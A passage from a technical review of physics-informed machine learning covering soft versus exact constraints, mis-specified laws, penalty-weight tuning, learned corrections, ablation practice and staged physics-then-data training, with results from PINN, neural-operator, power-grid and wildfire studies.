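Equigrad's effect on thermal conductivity predictions depended on the method of calculation. One method uses the crystal's symmetry to skip some of the displacements, which is valid only if the model respects rotation. With this shortcut, equigrad cut the error score from 0.868 to 0.365. Without the shortcut, the scores were similar, at 0.222 without equigrad and 0.232 with it. MACE, which has exact rotational symmetry, scored 0.412 with or without the shortcut. The shortcut still increased the error of the model trained with equigrad, as expected of a soft constraint, which enforces the symmetry only approximately.

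Bigi and colleagues note that networks learn rotational symmetry well from rotated copies of the data, and that users can easily monitor and correct the remaining error, neither of which is true of energy conservation. Exact rotational symmetry also limits which operations a network may use, and some of them run slowly on graphics cards. In *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) think this problem can be overcome, since well-implemented models with exact symmetry have matched the best trade-offs between speed and accuracy. *MLIP Arena* reports that the earlier Orb models, which were trained without equigrad, lost rotational symmetry on unfamiliar structures.

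### When an exact form is impractical or wrong

Many laws are hard to build into a model exactly. Even with a trial function that satisfies the boundary conditions, the differential equation inside the region stays in the loss, because no known general formula satisfies an arbitrary equation for every setting of the model's parameters.

Projection applies to a wider range of constraints, but without a formula for the nearest permitted point, the program has to solve an optimisation problem for every prediction, in training and in use. Nguyen and Donti (2025), in *FSNet*, propose a step that takes less computation. Their method starts from the network's prediction and runs gradient descent on the squared violation until the violation is below a small tolerance. It trains the network through these steps, and the loss also penalises the distance the correction covers, so the network learns to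 start close to a permitted point. Under certain assumptions about the constraints, they prove that the violation shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. On convex problems, the solutions were within 0.2% of the best possible. The result is permitted but may not be the nearest permitted point, and the assumptions may fail for complicated constraints.

The other danger is a law that is only approximately true. Suppose the reservoir also loses 2 cubic metres a second through its bed, which the budget leaves out. The true inflow, outflow and change in storage are 50, 30 and 18. The closest a model with the budget built in can get is 49⅓, 30⅔ and 18⅔, however much data it has. With a penalty weight of 0.1 on the squared budget error, added to the sum of squared errors, each quantity would be off by about 0.15.

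Small mismatches of this kind are common even in simulated data. Chapman and colleagues checked the water budget in the output of the climate model their emulator imitates. On average the budget closed to within 0.024%, but individual six-hour steps were off by about 2.2% because the output consists of time averages. If an emulator closes the budget at every step, its rain must therefore differ from the reference by about that much, even with perfect evaporation and storage. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) describes an energy correction for a later version of ACE, designed to conserve energy only as well as the model being imitated. The team switched it on only in the last stage of training, once the network could predict the quantities in the energy budget.

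Physics links energy and force exactly, but the forces recorded in training data may not quite match the recorded energies. This is because quantum calculations for metals often smooth the electrons' energy levels, and large datasets mix calculations with different settings. Bigi and colleagues suggest this may be one reason why networks that predict energy and force separately have done better on some datasets with many metals.

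## When the encoded knowledge and the data disagree

Physics mismatch is the difference between the law written into a penalty and the process that produced the data. The leaking reservoir is a simple case. Modelers also leave out effects they consider small, borrow constants measured on a different sample, or apply an equation for an ideal shape to a real object. The data can also be wrong, for example when they come from a simulation that solves the right equation inaccurately. *Euler operators for mis-specified physics-informed neural networks* calls a problem "mis-specified" when no solution of the equations agrees with the real data. The data-fit term and the penalty then cannot both reach zero, and the weight λ determines how the remaining error is split between them.

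### The best weight for an imperfect law

Consider again a model that consists of a single number u, and call its true value u*. The data give an average y = u* + e, where the noise e has mean zero and variance σ². This is the variance of the average, so it falls as measurements accumulate. The law gives a value p = u* + δ, which is off by a fixed amount δ. Minimising (u − y)² + λ(u − p)² gives

u = (y + λp)/(1 + λ)

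The error of this estimate is (e + λδ)/(1 + λ). If we square it and average over the noise, the product of e and δ drops out because e averages to zero:

mean squared error = (σ² + λ²δ²)/(1 + λ)²

A larger λ suppresses more of the noise but lets in more of the law's error. The expression is lowest at λ = σ²/δ², where it equals σ²δ²/(σ² + δ²). This minimum is smaller than both σ², the error of the data alone, and δ², the error of the law alone, so a wrong law can still improve the estimate with a suitable weight.

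The table gives the mean squared error for δ = 0.5, first with scarce data and then with 100 times as much.

| λ | Scarce data (σ² = 1) | 100 times more data (σ² = 0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (data alone) | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.0096 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| infinite (hard constraint) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With scarce data, the best weight λ is 4, which cuts the error to a fifth of what it is without a penalty. With 100 times more data, the same weight makes the error 16 times larger than using no penalty. That weight starts to do harm once σ² falls below 1/6, which takes only a little more than six times the original data. The best weight for the large dataset is 0.04, and it reduces the error by almost nothing. Anyone who tunes λ on a small dataset therefore has to tune it again when more data arrive.

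The ratio σ²/δ² resembles the one from the Bayesian reading of λ, with the law's actual error in place of the violation the builder expects. Wikle, North and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistician's Overview of Mechanistic-Informed Modeling*, likewise describe the variance of the residual in a Bayesian PINN as a prior belief in how well the equation represents the process. They trace the idea to weather forecasting in the 1950s, when Yoshi Sasaki combined observations and equations in one quantity to minimise. In the "strong constraint" version, the forecast had to follow the equations exactly. A later "weak constraint" version allows an error at each time step and penalises its square, divided by an assumed error variance. Forecasters who use it set the weight by estimating how wrong their model is.

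Model builders rarely know δ, and in a PINN it varies between collocation points. Suppose the drink cools with k = 0.1 but the penalty uses k = 0.11. The residual of the true curve is then 0.01 × (T − 20), which is 0.7 °C per minute at the start and half that after seven minutes. A single λ for all collocation points is therefore too high at the start or too low later.

### The consistency barrier

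*On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data* examines the opposite case, in which the law is exact but the data are wrong. The researchers added a source term to Burgers' equation so that a known formula solves it exactly. They then solved it with an ordinary simulation on coarse, medium and fine grids. Coarser grids give less accurate solutions, so the three sets of data depart from the law by different amounts.

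Each PINN had four data points from one of these simulations, one exact boundary value and 1,000 collocation points. The table gives root-mean-square errors against the exact formula over the whole region.

| Source of the data | Error of the data | Error of the PINN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse grid, 81 points | 0.281 | 0.0965 |
| Medium grid, 641 points | 0.00189 | 0.00102 |
| Fine grid, 7,121 points | 0.0000035 | 0.0000053 |
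| Exact formula | 0 | 0.0000066 |

With coarse data, the penalty removed about two thirds of the error, and with medium data a little under half. The remaining error varied with the quality of the data. The researchers call this limit the consistency barrier. It arises because the data-fit term is smallest when the network reproduces the data, including its errors, so the term keeps pulling the network away from the exact solution at every measured point.

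When trained on fine data, the network was less accurate than the data itself. Exact data did not help, so the network and its training limited the accuracy in this case.

In the one-number formula, δ = 0 when the law is exact, and the error then falls steadily as λ grows. A PINN with an exact equation and an exact boundary value might therefore do better if it gave the coarse data very little weight. All four scenarios include the data, so it is unclear how much of the 0.0965 error came from those four points.

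The researchers also varied the weights to trace the Pareto front for each dataset. With medium, fine or exact data, the front had a sharp elbow where both the residual and the misfit were small. With coarse data, the misfit levelled off at about 10⁻³ however heavily it was weighted, and reaching even that level required a much larger residual. With fine data, the misfit fell to about 10⁻¹¹. This levelling off is a useful warning because a builder can see it without knowing the true solution, but it does not show whether the error is in the law or the data.

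Held-out data may not reveal an error that is also in the training data. Suppose the true value is 10 and a simulation gives 10.3 in both the training and test data. A model that predicts 10.3 gets a perfect score, while a model that predicts 10.1 appears to be off by 0.2, although it is three times closer to the truth.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in a second experiment, in which one network covered a range of viscosities. Measured against the exact formula, the network trained on coarse data had about a tenth of the simulation's error. Measured against held-out values from the coarse simulation, that correction would appear as error. On simulated test data, the network trained on the fine simulation scored slightly better than the one trained on exact values. The researchers expected this, since a prediction closer to the truth is farther from flawed test data.

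### Blood flow from ultrasound

Ultrasound scanners can track tiny bubbles in the blood from frame to frame, which gives a noisy velocity at each point of a flat slice through an artery. In *Dynamic Reconstruction of Ultrasound-Derived Flow Fields With Physics-Informed Neural Fields*, Patel, Kreusser and Fraser (2025) trained a network to reproduce such a field while roughly obeying the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They wrote the equations in terms of vorticity, the local spin of the fluid, because this form omits pressure, which ultrasound cannot measure. The physics penalty also covered conservation of fluid and the requirement that blood not move at the wall.

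To choose the penalty's weight, Patel and colleagues kept the other weights at 1 and tried values from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 on a simulated flow with a moderate amount of noise. They measured the error in the flow field, in the average velocity over a heartbeat and in the velocity profile across the tube. With weights above 10⁻⁶, the model did worse than the noisy input. At 10⁻⁶ and below, it improved on the input, generally by more at smaller weights. They chose 10⁻⁶ because it was the largest weight that still reduced all three errors, although a smaller one would have been more accurate.

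They had expected to need small weights for two reasons. The Navier–Stokes equations describe flow in three dimensions, but the scanner cannot measure motion into or out of its slice, so the two-dimensional residual is not exactly zero even for the true flow. The position of the artery wall is also uncertain in real scans, so the penalty may impose zero velocity in the wrong place.

The second reason cannot explain the sweep, because the simulated data had exact walls. The first may explain part of it, because in a round tube friction also acts between the slice and the fluid in front of and behind it, and a two-dimensional equation leaves this out.

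The sizes of the terms probably matter too. The network's input features had typical frequencies of about 10 cycles per unit of distance, or k = 63 in sin(kx). The friction term contains third derivatives of the velocity, divided by the Reynolds number, which compares inertia with friction and was 500 here. An error at that frequency therefore affects the squared residual about (63³/500)² ≈ 250,000 times as strongly as the data-fit term. A weight of one millionth mostly offsets this difference in scale, and does not mean that the law was a million times less important than the data. The finding that a heavier penalty damaged the reconstruction still stands, but it comes from one simulated dataset and short training runs of 50 passes.

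### A wrong law with a low loss

When a PINN's only data are initial and boundary values, an error in the equation may not increase the loss. If the builder enters k = 0.2 for the cooling drink instead of 0.1, the curve 20 + 70e^(−0.2t) starts at the right temperature and has zero residual everywhere, even though it solves the wrong equation.

*Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports this behaviour in trained networks. For Burgers' equation and for flow in a box with a moving lid, networks with a wrong coefficient reached training losses equal to or below those of networks with the right one, although their solutions differed substantially. In a sweep over Reynolds numbers for the box, networks given the correct value of 100 matched the flow at 100 best on average, and those given 150 matched the flow at 150 best. A loss near zero is therefore evidence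 that a network has solved the equations it was given, but not that those equations are correct.

Measurements inside the region can reveal the conflict, because the wrong curve doesn't fit them. Two common remedies are to let training adjust the law's constants or to add a correction to the law. Either one is more likely to remove the visible mismatch than to fix what caused it.

### Constants that absorb the error

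Making k trainable completely fixes the cooling example because the law had the right form and only the value of k was wrong. If the form is wrong, training still finds the best-fitting constant, but that constant may not have its physical meaning.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) illustrates this with a simple machine. Without friction, the machine would turn effort x into work y = βx, with a true efficiency of β = 0.65. Friction reduces the actual work to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). O'Hagan fitted the frictionless law to noisy measurements. The table shows the resulting estimates of β, with their standard errors, for different ranges of x.

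| Measurements | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

More data make the estimate more precise but do not remove its bias. With 91 measurements between 0.1 and 4, the estimate is more than six standard errors from the true efficiency. The bias also improves the predictions. At x = 2 the real machine does 1.18 units of work, while the law predicts 1.13 with β = 0.565 and 1.30 with the true value of 0.65. A method that minimises prediction error will therefore move away from the true value.

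Fock (2026), in *Wrong Operator or Blind Design?*, found the same effect in PINNs. The simulated temperature along a rod was the sum of three waves that spread heat at rates of 0.010, 0.005 and 0.020, but the equation in the penalty had a single rate. When all three waves really did share one rate, the PINN recovered it to within 0.2%. With three different rates it settled about 30% below 0.010, the rate of the largest wave. An ordinary curve fit with no network gave nearly the same value, so training was not the cause. (No single rate is correct here, so the 30% measures the distance from the rate a scientist would most likely want.)

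Checking prediction accuracy would not have revealed that the learned rate was wrong. A simpler model that solved the equation and learned only the rate had a prediction error of about 4% of the typical temperature. Once the measurement noise reached 7%, this error was about half the noise, but the rate was still 30% off.

A practical way to detect a wrong law is to fit it to different ranges of the data, because the correct law would give the same estimate on each range apart from noise. In O'Hagan's table, the estimate falls from 0.605 to 0.529 as the measurements move to higher effort. Fock refitted the rate on four successive quarters of the time span, and it drifted by 27% of its nominal value, because the waves fade at different speeds and each quarter contains a different mixture.

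Fock also tested a statistic that needs only one fit. It compares two measures of how sharply the data determine the constant, which agree on average only if the law is right. In tests on 30 simulated datasets per case, it flagged both wrong laws every time at noise levels up to 7%, and it flagged the right law in one of 30 datasets. At about 14% noise, it caught the first wrong law 30% of the time. It also missed a wrong rate for a wave too small to affect the data. Incomplete training could make a correct law look wrong, so Fock recommends repeating the fit with an ordinary solver before concluding that the law is wrong.

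A correct law does not guarantee an accurate constant either. In Fock's experiments with the right equation, the error in the rate was 0.004% when the rate was the only unknown, 1.5% when a network also had to learn the temperature, and 7% when the rate could vary along the rod. *PDE-constrained inverse problems at the √n rate via debiased physics-informed neural networks* (2026) attributes this bias to the network's slow convergence and proposes a second step that removes its leading effect on the constant. This step does not correct errors in the law. The *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) state that a physics penalty narrows the range of possible solutions but does not in general make an ambiguous constant identifiable.

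Independent knowledge of the constant helps. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) includes an optional loss term that encodes prior knowledge about the constants. If a separate test had put β close to 0.65, such a term would keep the estimate from falling to 0.565. The misfit would then stay visible, which might lead someone to look for friction.

### Learned corrections

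The other remedy is to treat the law as incomplete and learn the missing part. For the model with one number, the penalty (u − p)² becomes (u − p − c)², where c is trainable. Training can then set c = u − p for any u, so the penalty can always be reduced to zero and the law has no influence.

To prevent this, the builder can penalise the correction as well, with a term μc². Minimising over c leaves the penalty

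(λμ/(λ + μ)) × (u − p)²

This is the original penalty with a smaller weight. With λ = 4 and μ = 1, the weight is 0.8. For a single number, a learned correction therefore has the same effect as lowering λ. It becomes more useful when the law covers many points, because the builder can then restrict the shape of the correction, for example to smooth functions, and still enforce the rest of the law.

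Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, introduced the standard statistical version. They treat a measurement as the simulator's output plus a discrepancy plus noise. They model the discrepancy, an unknown function of the inputs, as a Gaussian process, which favours smooth functions close to zero. They illustrated the method with data from a release of nuclear radiation at Tomsk in Russia.

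For the simple machine, adding the discrepancy term made the estimate of β much less certain, and more data no longer made it confidently wrong. The estimate still missed the true value of 0.65, but predictions within the range of the data became accurate and improved with more measurements. Predictions at x = 6 from data below 4 were acceptable, but more data did not improve them, and predictions got worse at higher effort, because the method has no information about the discrepancy far from the data.

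Every β has a discrepancy that fits the data perfectly. At x = 2, the real machine does 1.18 units of work. With β = 0.65 the model predicts 1.30 and the discrepancy is −0.12, while with β = 0.5 the model predicts 1.00 and the discrepancy is 0.18. Even unlimited data would not distinguish the two, but knowledge about friction does. O'Hagan required the discrepancy to be zero at zero effort, to start out flat and to slope downwards after that. Its slope at zero effort is 0.65 − β, so it can start flat only if β = 0.65. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, found that only realistic assumptions of this kind recovered the true value.

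A neural network can replace the Gaussian process. Ma, Boullé and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification*, work with neural operators, networks that map the inputs of a whole family of equations, such as starting conditions, to their solutions. They say that a wrong penalty biases the solution towards the wrong physics and that its gradients conflict with those of the data-fit term. They add a second network that takes the input and the predicted solution and adds a correction to the residual. This substantially reduced the errors in tests on reactions, fluids and elastic materials.

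The loss has no term that limits the size of the correction, so in principle the correction network could cancel any residual. The data restrain it, as does the requirement that one network serve every member of the family. With little data, this restraint may be weak.

Corrections can also make a model's error bars more reliable. *Latent representation learning based model correction and uncertainty quantification for PDEs* (2026) describes a case where a wrong reaction term made both the predictions and their error bars unreliable. Adding a correction network improved the predictions and brought the errors back within the error bars.

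Wikle and colleagues warn that the physics and the discrepancy can be confounded when both are flexible. They suggest restricting the discrepancy to a different scale in space or time from the equation's, for instance by letting it vary only over short distances. This requires knowing something about the error in advance, as in the friction example.

If the builder can identify the missing effect, writing it into the law works better than a general correction. Fock compared the two on the rod with three rates, using a correction network that Zou and others proposed in 2024. At 2.9% noise, the error in the rate was 16.5% with the correction and 1.4% with a separate rate for each wave. At about 14% noise, the corrected network did worse than the same network without a correction, and at the highest noise level its error was nearly twice that of the uncorrected network.

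## Measuring whether the penalty helps

The effect of a penalty term depends on its weight, the amount of data and how well the law matches the process, so builders have to measure it. They usually do this with an ablation, in which they retrain the model without the penalty, keep everything else the same and compare the results.

The networks with and without the penalty also need the same amount of tuning. Suppose a team trains a network with 20 different penalty weights, keeps the best one and compares it with a single run without the penalty. Training runs differ by chance. In one experiment described below, the error of a network without a penalty averaged 0.0480, with a standard deviation of 0.0081 between runs. If the penalty did nothing and the 20 runs varied by the same amount, the best of them would have an error of about 0.033 on average, nearly a third lower. The comparison is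 fair only if the network without the penalty also gets 20 attempts, for example with different learning rates.

The penalty should also be tested with different amounts of training data. The semantic loss helped greatly on MNIST with 100 labels but hardly at all with all of them, so testing only one of these cases would have been misleading. The test data should include cases unlike the training data, because a penalty can act on unlabeled inputs and may help most there. Violations should be reported separately from error. In Beucler and colleagues' climate experiment, a heavy penalty removed most of the violation but more than doubled the squared error. A combined score could show this as a gain or a loss, depending on how it weighted the two.

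### Physics first, data second

A network normally learns from the penalty and the data at the same time. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Rethinking How to Leverage Cheap Physics for Data-Efficient Neural Operators*, tested using them in two stages instead. They first trained a network on the physics loss alone, using inputs without solutions, then kept its parameters and continued training on labelled data without the physics loss.

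The main test used Burgers' equation and a Fourier neural operator, a common type of neural operator that processes its input as a sum of waves. The network predicted how the flow develops from a starting state, and each label was a solution from a numerical solver. The physics stage made 50 passes through 50,000 starting states, and the data stage made 500 passes through up to 10,000 labels. The data-only network started from random parameters and trained for 500 passes with the same labels and settings.

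Zhang and Liang also tried five ways of mixing the two losses:

- adding them together
- adding them after multiplying the data loss by 0.1
- rescaling each loss by its initial size and giving the physics a weight of 0.25
- the same with a weight of 0.75
- shifting gradually from the physics loss to the data loss

None of the five had a lower mean error than training on data alone. The table gives the relative error on test data for two of the four label budgets.

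| Labels | Data only | Gradual shift | Physics first, then data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1317 | 0.1382 | 0.0452 |
| 10,000 | 0.0480 | 0.0528 | 0.0224 |

With 1,000 labels, the staged network was slightly more accurate than the data-only network with 10,000.

The comparison with joint training is weaker than the comparison with data alone. Apart from the gradual schedule, the lowest physics weight was 0.25, and Patel and colleagues needed a weight of one millionth for blood flow. A proper sweep of the weights might have found a joint loss that works. The staged network also trained for longer, since the physics stage took 757 seconds on top of 1,903 for the data stage. The extra time probably matters little, because a physics stage of ten passes took only 151 seconds and brought the error down to 0.0256.

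After 50 passes of the physics stage alone, the network's error was 0.118, more than twice that of the data-only network, but it was a much better starting point than random parameters. Zhang and Liang then removed parts of the physics loss. Without the boundary term, the final error was 0.0193, slightly lower than with it. With only the boundary term, the final error was 0.9999 even after 500 passes through 10,000 labels, which is what a network gets by predicting zero everywhere. The boundary condition here only requires the two ends of the region to match, and any constant satisfies that, so the network probably collapsed to a trivial answer that gradient descent could not leave.

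The gains were smaller on most other problems. With the same type of network, the staged method cut the error by about 10% for flow through porous material and for two-dimensional Navier–Stokes. It cut the error by 37% for a gas flow, although the physics loss there used simplified equations. With two other types of neural operator, the error on the gas flow fell by only 1% to 1.5%. The largest reduction, 63%, was on an advection equation, where the three data-only runs had a mean error of 0.066 and a standard deviation of 0.049. At least one of those runs must have gone badly, so much of the gain may come from avoiding bad runs.

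They also tried using the physics residual to choose which inputs to label. Larger residuals tended to occur where the network's error was larger, with a correlation of 0.66 after rescaling. But labelling inputs chosen by their residuals gave an error of 0.151 at best, compared with 0.148 for inputs chosen at random. Labelling an input that is hard to predict may not improve the network's predictions for other inputs much.

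### Which errors the physics removes

Zhang and Liang explain the benefit of the physics stage with a simplified model, in which the network's output is linear in its parameters. The error then splits into independent directions, each a particular combination of parameters. In each direction, the labels pull the parameters towards the truth with a strength s, which can be zero if no labelled example depends on that combination. After T training steps of size η on the labels, the part of the error left over from the start is

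(1 − ηs)^T × starting error

With a learning rate of η = 0.1, T = 100 steps and a starting error of 1, the labels reduce the error to about 0.00003 in a direction with s = 1, so the starting point hardly matters. In a direction with s = 0.001, the error is still 0.99, so the result depends almost entirely on where training started.

A physics stage run to convergence replaces the starting error with the mismatch β, the distance between the value that minimizes the physics loss and the true value. If β = 0.3, the second direction ends with an error of 0.30 instead of 0.99. If β = 1.5, it ends with an error of 1.49, so the physics stage has made it worse. Over all directions that the physics affects, the stage helps if the sum of squared mismatches is less than the sum of squared starting errors. Both sums weight each direction by how much of its error remains after the data stage and how much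 it matters on the test inputs.

Stopping the physics stage early can leave a smaller error than finishing it. If the error starts at +1 and the full stage would bring it to −0.3, the error passes through zero on the way.

The same model can be used to compare staged and joint training. Suppose the labels and the penalty pull equally hard in some direction, and β = 0.3. With noise-free labels, joint training settles halfway between the two, at an error of 0.15, however long it runs. The staged method ends at zero error because the data stage eventually erases whatever the physics stage left in this direction. This erasure can be a disadvantage when the labels are noisy. With a noise variance of 1, joint training is better in this direction for up to 33 labels and worse beyond that. The same trade-off determines the best penalty weight for an imperfect law.

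The model does not really explain why the joint losses failed on Burgers' equation. The solver that produced the labels used the same equation as the physics loss, so the two differed only by numerical approximation error, which should have been small. Badly scaled or conflicting gradients are a more likely cause, but the model treats directions as independent and so leaves out conflicts between them.

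### Label budgets and unfamiliar inputs

The staged method's advantage was largest when labels were scarce and generally shrank as labels were added. On Burgers' equation, it did better with 200 labels than data-only training did with 2,000. It needed about 80% fewer labels than data-only training for the gas flow, but only 25% fewer for the air pressure around aircraft wing sections.

Medvedev, Armbruster and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models for Partial Differential Equations*, covered a wider range, from 1 to 4,096 labels. The task was to solve Poisson's equation on a square, where the sources of heat or electric charge were smooth round blobs. They trained one Fourier neural operator on inputs labelled with their solutions, and another on the same inputs without solutions, using only the equation. The physics-trained network was more accurate with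 few examples, but the data-trained one was more accurate with 128 or more.

They also adapted Poseidon, a model that other researchers had pretrained on many simulated fluid flows. The data-only version needed at least 32 labels to reach the accuracy that a hybrid version, trained with both losses, reached with one. The hybrid was also trained on a stream of new unlabelled inputs, so this gain comes from the penalty and the extra inputs together.

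Medvedev and colleagues measured the equation's residual separately from the error, and the two measures ranked the models differently. With 2,048 labels, the versions of Poseidon trained with labels had much lower errors than the one trained on physics alone, but the data-only version had a larger residual than the physics-only one. This can happen because second derivatives magnify small ripples in a prediction.

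The test on unfamiliar inputs used 50 sources with shapes such as checkerboards, spirals and stripes. The hybrid did best by a wide margin when there were few labels. But its extra unlabelled training inputs had the same kinds of shapes, so the test sources were not unfamiliar to it. A cleaner test would have kept some shapes out of training. The result does show a practical advantage of penalties, since a builder who knows which inputs to expect can train on them without solving the equation.

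Zhang and Liang ran a cleaner test, because their physics stage used only starting states of the same kind as those in the labeled data. For Burgers' equation, they tripled the height of the starting waves, raised their frequency, did both, or replaced them with random fields. The staged network had a lower mean error in every case. For two-dimensional Navier–Stokes, the error fell by 12% to 14% on unfamiliar inputs and by 10% on familiar ones. This difference is too small to suggest that the physics stage helps much more away from the training data.

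### Two ways to miss a vortex street

When a fluid flows fast enough past a cylinder, swirls break away regularly from alternate sides of the cylinder. Shah (2026), in *Complementary, Not Cumulative*, trained networks to reproduce this flow in a channel, with or without the physics loss and with or without data. The data were 40,000 points, about 1% of a conventional simulation. The table gives the relative error for each part of the flow.

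| Training | Velocity along the channel | Velocity across the channel | Pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics only | 68.3% | 86.2% | 118.4% |
| Data only | 21.6% | 108.3% | 35.5% |
| Both | 19.8% | 70.5% | 36.1% |

The physics-only network predicted a smooth flow that barely changed in time. The data-only network produced swirls of roughly the right strength at the wrong moments. Shah writes that the data-only network did not outperform the physics-only one, but its errors were about a third as large for two of the three quantities.

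The errors in the middle column can be misleading. Predicting zero for a wave gives a relative error of 100%, while predicting the right height but the wrong phase gives 2 sin(φ/2), where φ is the phase error. This exceeds 100% when φ is more than 60 degrees, so a network that predicts oscillations with the wrong phase can score worse than one that predicts none. This seems to have happened here. The network with both losses had the lowest error across the channel, but its oscillations downstream of the cylinder were only 0.5% as strong as the real ones. Adding the physics loss thus reduced the error but almost entirely removed the swirls. Shah could detect this only by also recording the strength, frequency and timing of the oscillations.

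The experiment also shows a limit of testing changes one at a time. Shah started from the network with both losses and tried replacing its activation functions with sines and using causal training, which makes the network learn earlier times first. Either change alone left the error across the channel at 70.5%. Together they reduced it to 17.1%, and a different network shape with longer training reduced it further to 4.8%. Adding each change alone would suggest that neither matters, while removing either one from the final setup would suggest that it accounts for nearly all the gain. The data-only control used the plain network, so it is not clear how accurate a sine network would be with data alone.

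A further change, feeding position and time into the network as a set of waves, ruined the result. The physics loss dropped to about 0.000004 within 15 passes and stayed there, but the error across the channel was 99.8% because the network had collapsed to a trivial solution, an almost constant flow. Someone who checked only the physics loss would have rated this model as excellent.

### Power grids

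Grid operators must repeatedly find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading any line. Solving this problem exactly is slow, so researchers train neural networks on solved cases. A prediction close to the best solution is of little use if the power flowing into a point on the grid does not match the power flowing out.

*Scaling Laws for Physics-Aware ACOPF Surrogate Learning* (Li, Dey and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary data-fit training with training that used an augmented Lagrangian on the power balance and line limits. The largest network had 671 million parameters and trained on 192,000 solved cases from a grid with 2,000 buses (connection points). The columns on the right compare the two methods at about the same prediction loss.

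| | Data fit only | With constraints | Data fit only, same loss | With constraints, same loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction loss | 0.110 | 0.146 | 0.157 | 0.158 |
| Violation | 0.379 | 0.020 | 0.485 | 0.017 |
| Training time (hours) | 0.99 | 2.39 | 0.19 | 1.83 |

With the same number of training samples, the constraints cut violations 19-fold but raised the prediction loss by 32% and made training take 2.4 times as long. The right-hand comparison shows a 29-fold reduction for nearly ten times the training time. It slightly overstates the benefit of the constraints, because its data-fit model is an early checkpoint whose violations were still falling. Within the training budget, the network with constraints never matched the best prediction loss of the network without them.

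The study also covered networks of 100 to 671 million parameters and datasets of 48,000 to 240,000 cases. For data-fit training, the prediction loss fell in proportion to N^−0.95 × D^−0.60, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of cases. Doubling the network cut the loss by about 48%, and doubling the data cut it by about 34%. With the constraints, the exponents were −0.28 and −0.29, so doubling either one cut the loss by about 18%.

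The difference between the two sets of exponents does not establish that physics-aware training benefits less from scale, because the first set applies to the prediction loss alone and the second to the prediction loss plus the violation. Testing whether the constraints help less as data increases would require tracking the violations of both kinds of network across the same range. Each setting also had only one training run.

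The evidence on grid size is better. Li and colleagues trained 100-million-parameter networks on eight grids with 30 to 10,000 buses and measured the violation per bus, averaging two runs. Violations grew as the 1.20th power of grid size when the networks were trained only to fit data, and as the 0.51st power when the constraints were added. A grid ten times larger would therefore have 16 times the violation without the constraints and about 3 times with them. The benefit came almost entirely from power balance, since limits on individual lines depend more on local details. Even with the constraints, violations on the largest grids were too large to use the predictions directly, so the researchers suggest correcting them or using them as starting points for a conventional solver.

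Li and colleagues also suggest training on data first and adding the constraints afterwards, the opposite of the order that worked for Zhang and Liang. They infer this from the results and did not test it in an experiment. The two proposals have different aims. The last stage of training has the strongest influence on the finished model, so it makes sense to end with data if the goal is accuracy and with the constraints if the goal is a feasible answer. AlphaFold 2 also added the constraints last.

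### The most a shape rule can cost

Papers often report that a rule barely reduces accuracy, and treat this as evidence that the model is consistent with the science. Kriuk (2026) argues in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* that the size of the reduction depends mostly on the model's other inputs. The argument applies to shape rules, such as "fire severity must not fall as temperature rises".

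The proof is short. Consider all the models a builder could train, and among them the ones that obey the rule. A model that ignores temperature gives the same output at every temperature, so its output never falls as temperature rises, and it obeys the rule. The models that ignore temperature are therefore a subset of the models that obey the rule, which are a subset of all models. The best model in a larger set is at least as good as the best in a smaller one, so

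best error of all models ≤ best error with the rule ≤ best error without temperature

Subtracting the left-hand term from the other two shows that the rule cannot reduce accuracy by more than removing the temperature data would. This holds for any measure of accuracy. It also holds for rules that require a curve to be convex, change slowly or have a single peak, since a constant curve satisfies all of these.

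At worst, requiring that the answer not decrease as a feature increases lowers accuracy as much as removing the feature would. Suppose a feature is 0 or 1 equally often, and the correct answer is 1 when the feature is 0 and 0 when it is 1. The best model that obeys the rule is right half the time, the same as a model without the feature. A loss of accuracy near this limit therefore suggests that the rule is wrong.

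Kriuk tested this on 26,681 records of fires in Eurasia. The model, a set of decision trees, classified each fire as a controlled burn, an uncontrolled burn or a wildfire from temperature, humidity, wind and rain, with or without latitude and longitude. The rules were hard constraints on the direction in which each weather variable could change the severity. Kriuk estimated these directions from the training data, and 53 of 60 matched the textbook ones. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the three classes. This score combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

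| | With coordinates | Without coordinates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rules | 0.832 | 0.736 |
| With the rules | 0.784 | 0.389 |
| Weather data removed | 0.703 | 0.313 |
| Cost of the rules | 0.047 | 0.347 |
| Upper limit on the cost | 0.129 | 0.423 |

The same kind of rule hurt the model seven times as much without the coordinates. A fire's location reveals a lot about its climate, so a model with coordinates can obey the rules by relying less on the weather. In the right-hand column, the rules removed 82% of the benefit of the weather data. Someone who reported only the left-hand column would conclude that the rules did almost no harm.

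Each check changed one weather variable slightly and recorded which way the prediction moved. Without the rules, the model's prediction moved against the textbook direction in 48% of checks, close to the 50% expected by chance. The rate was also 48% without the coordinates, where enforcing the rules reduced accuracy seven times as much. The violation rate therefore does not predict the loss of accuracy, and a small loss does not show that the model had learned the rules.

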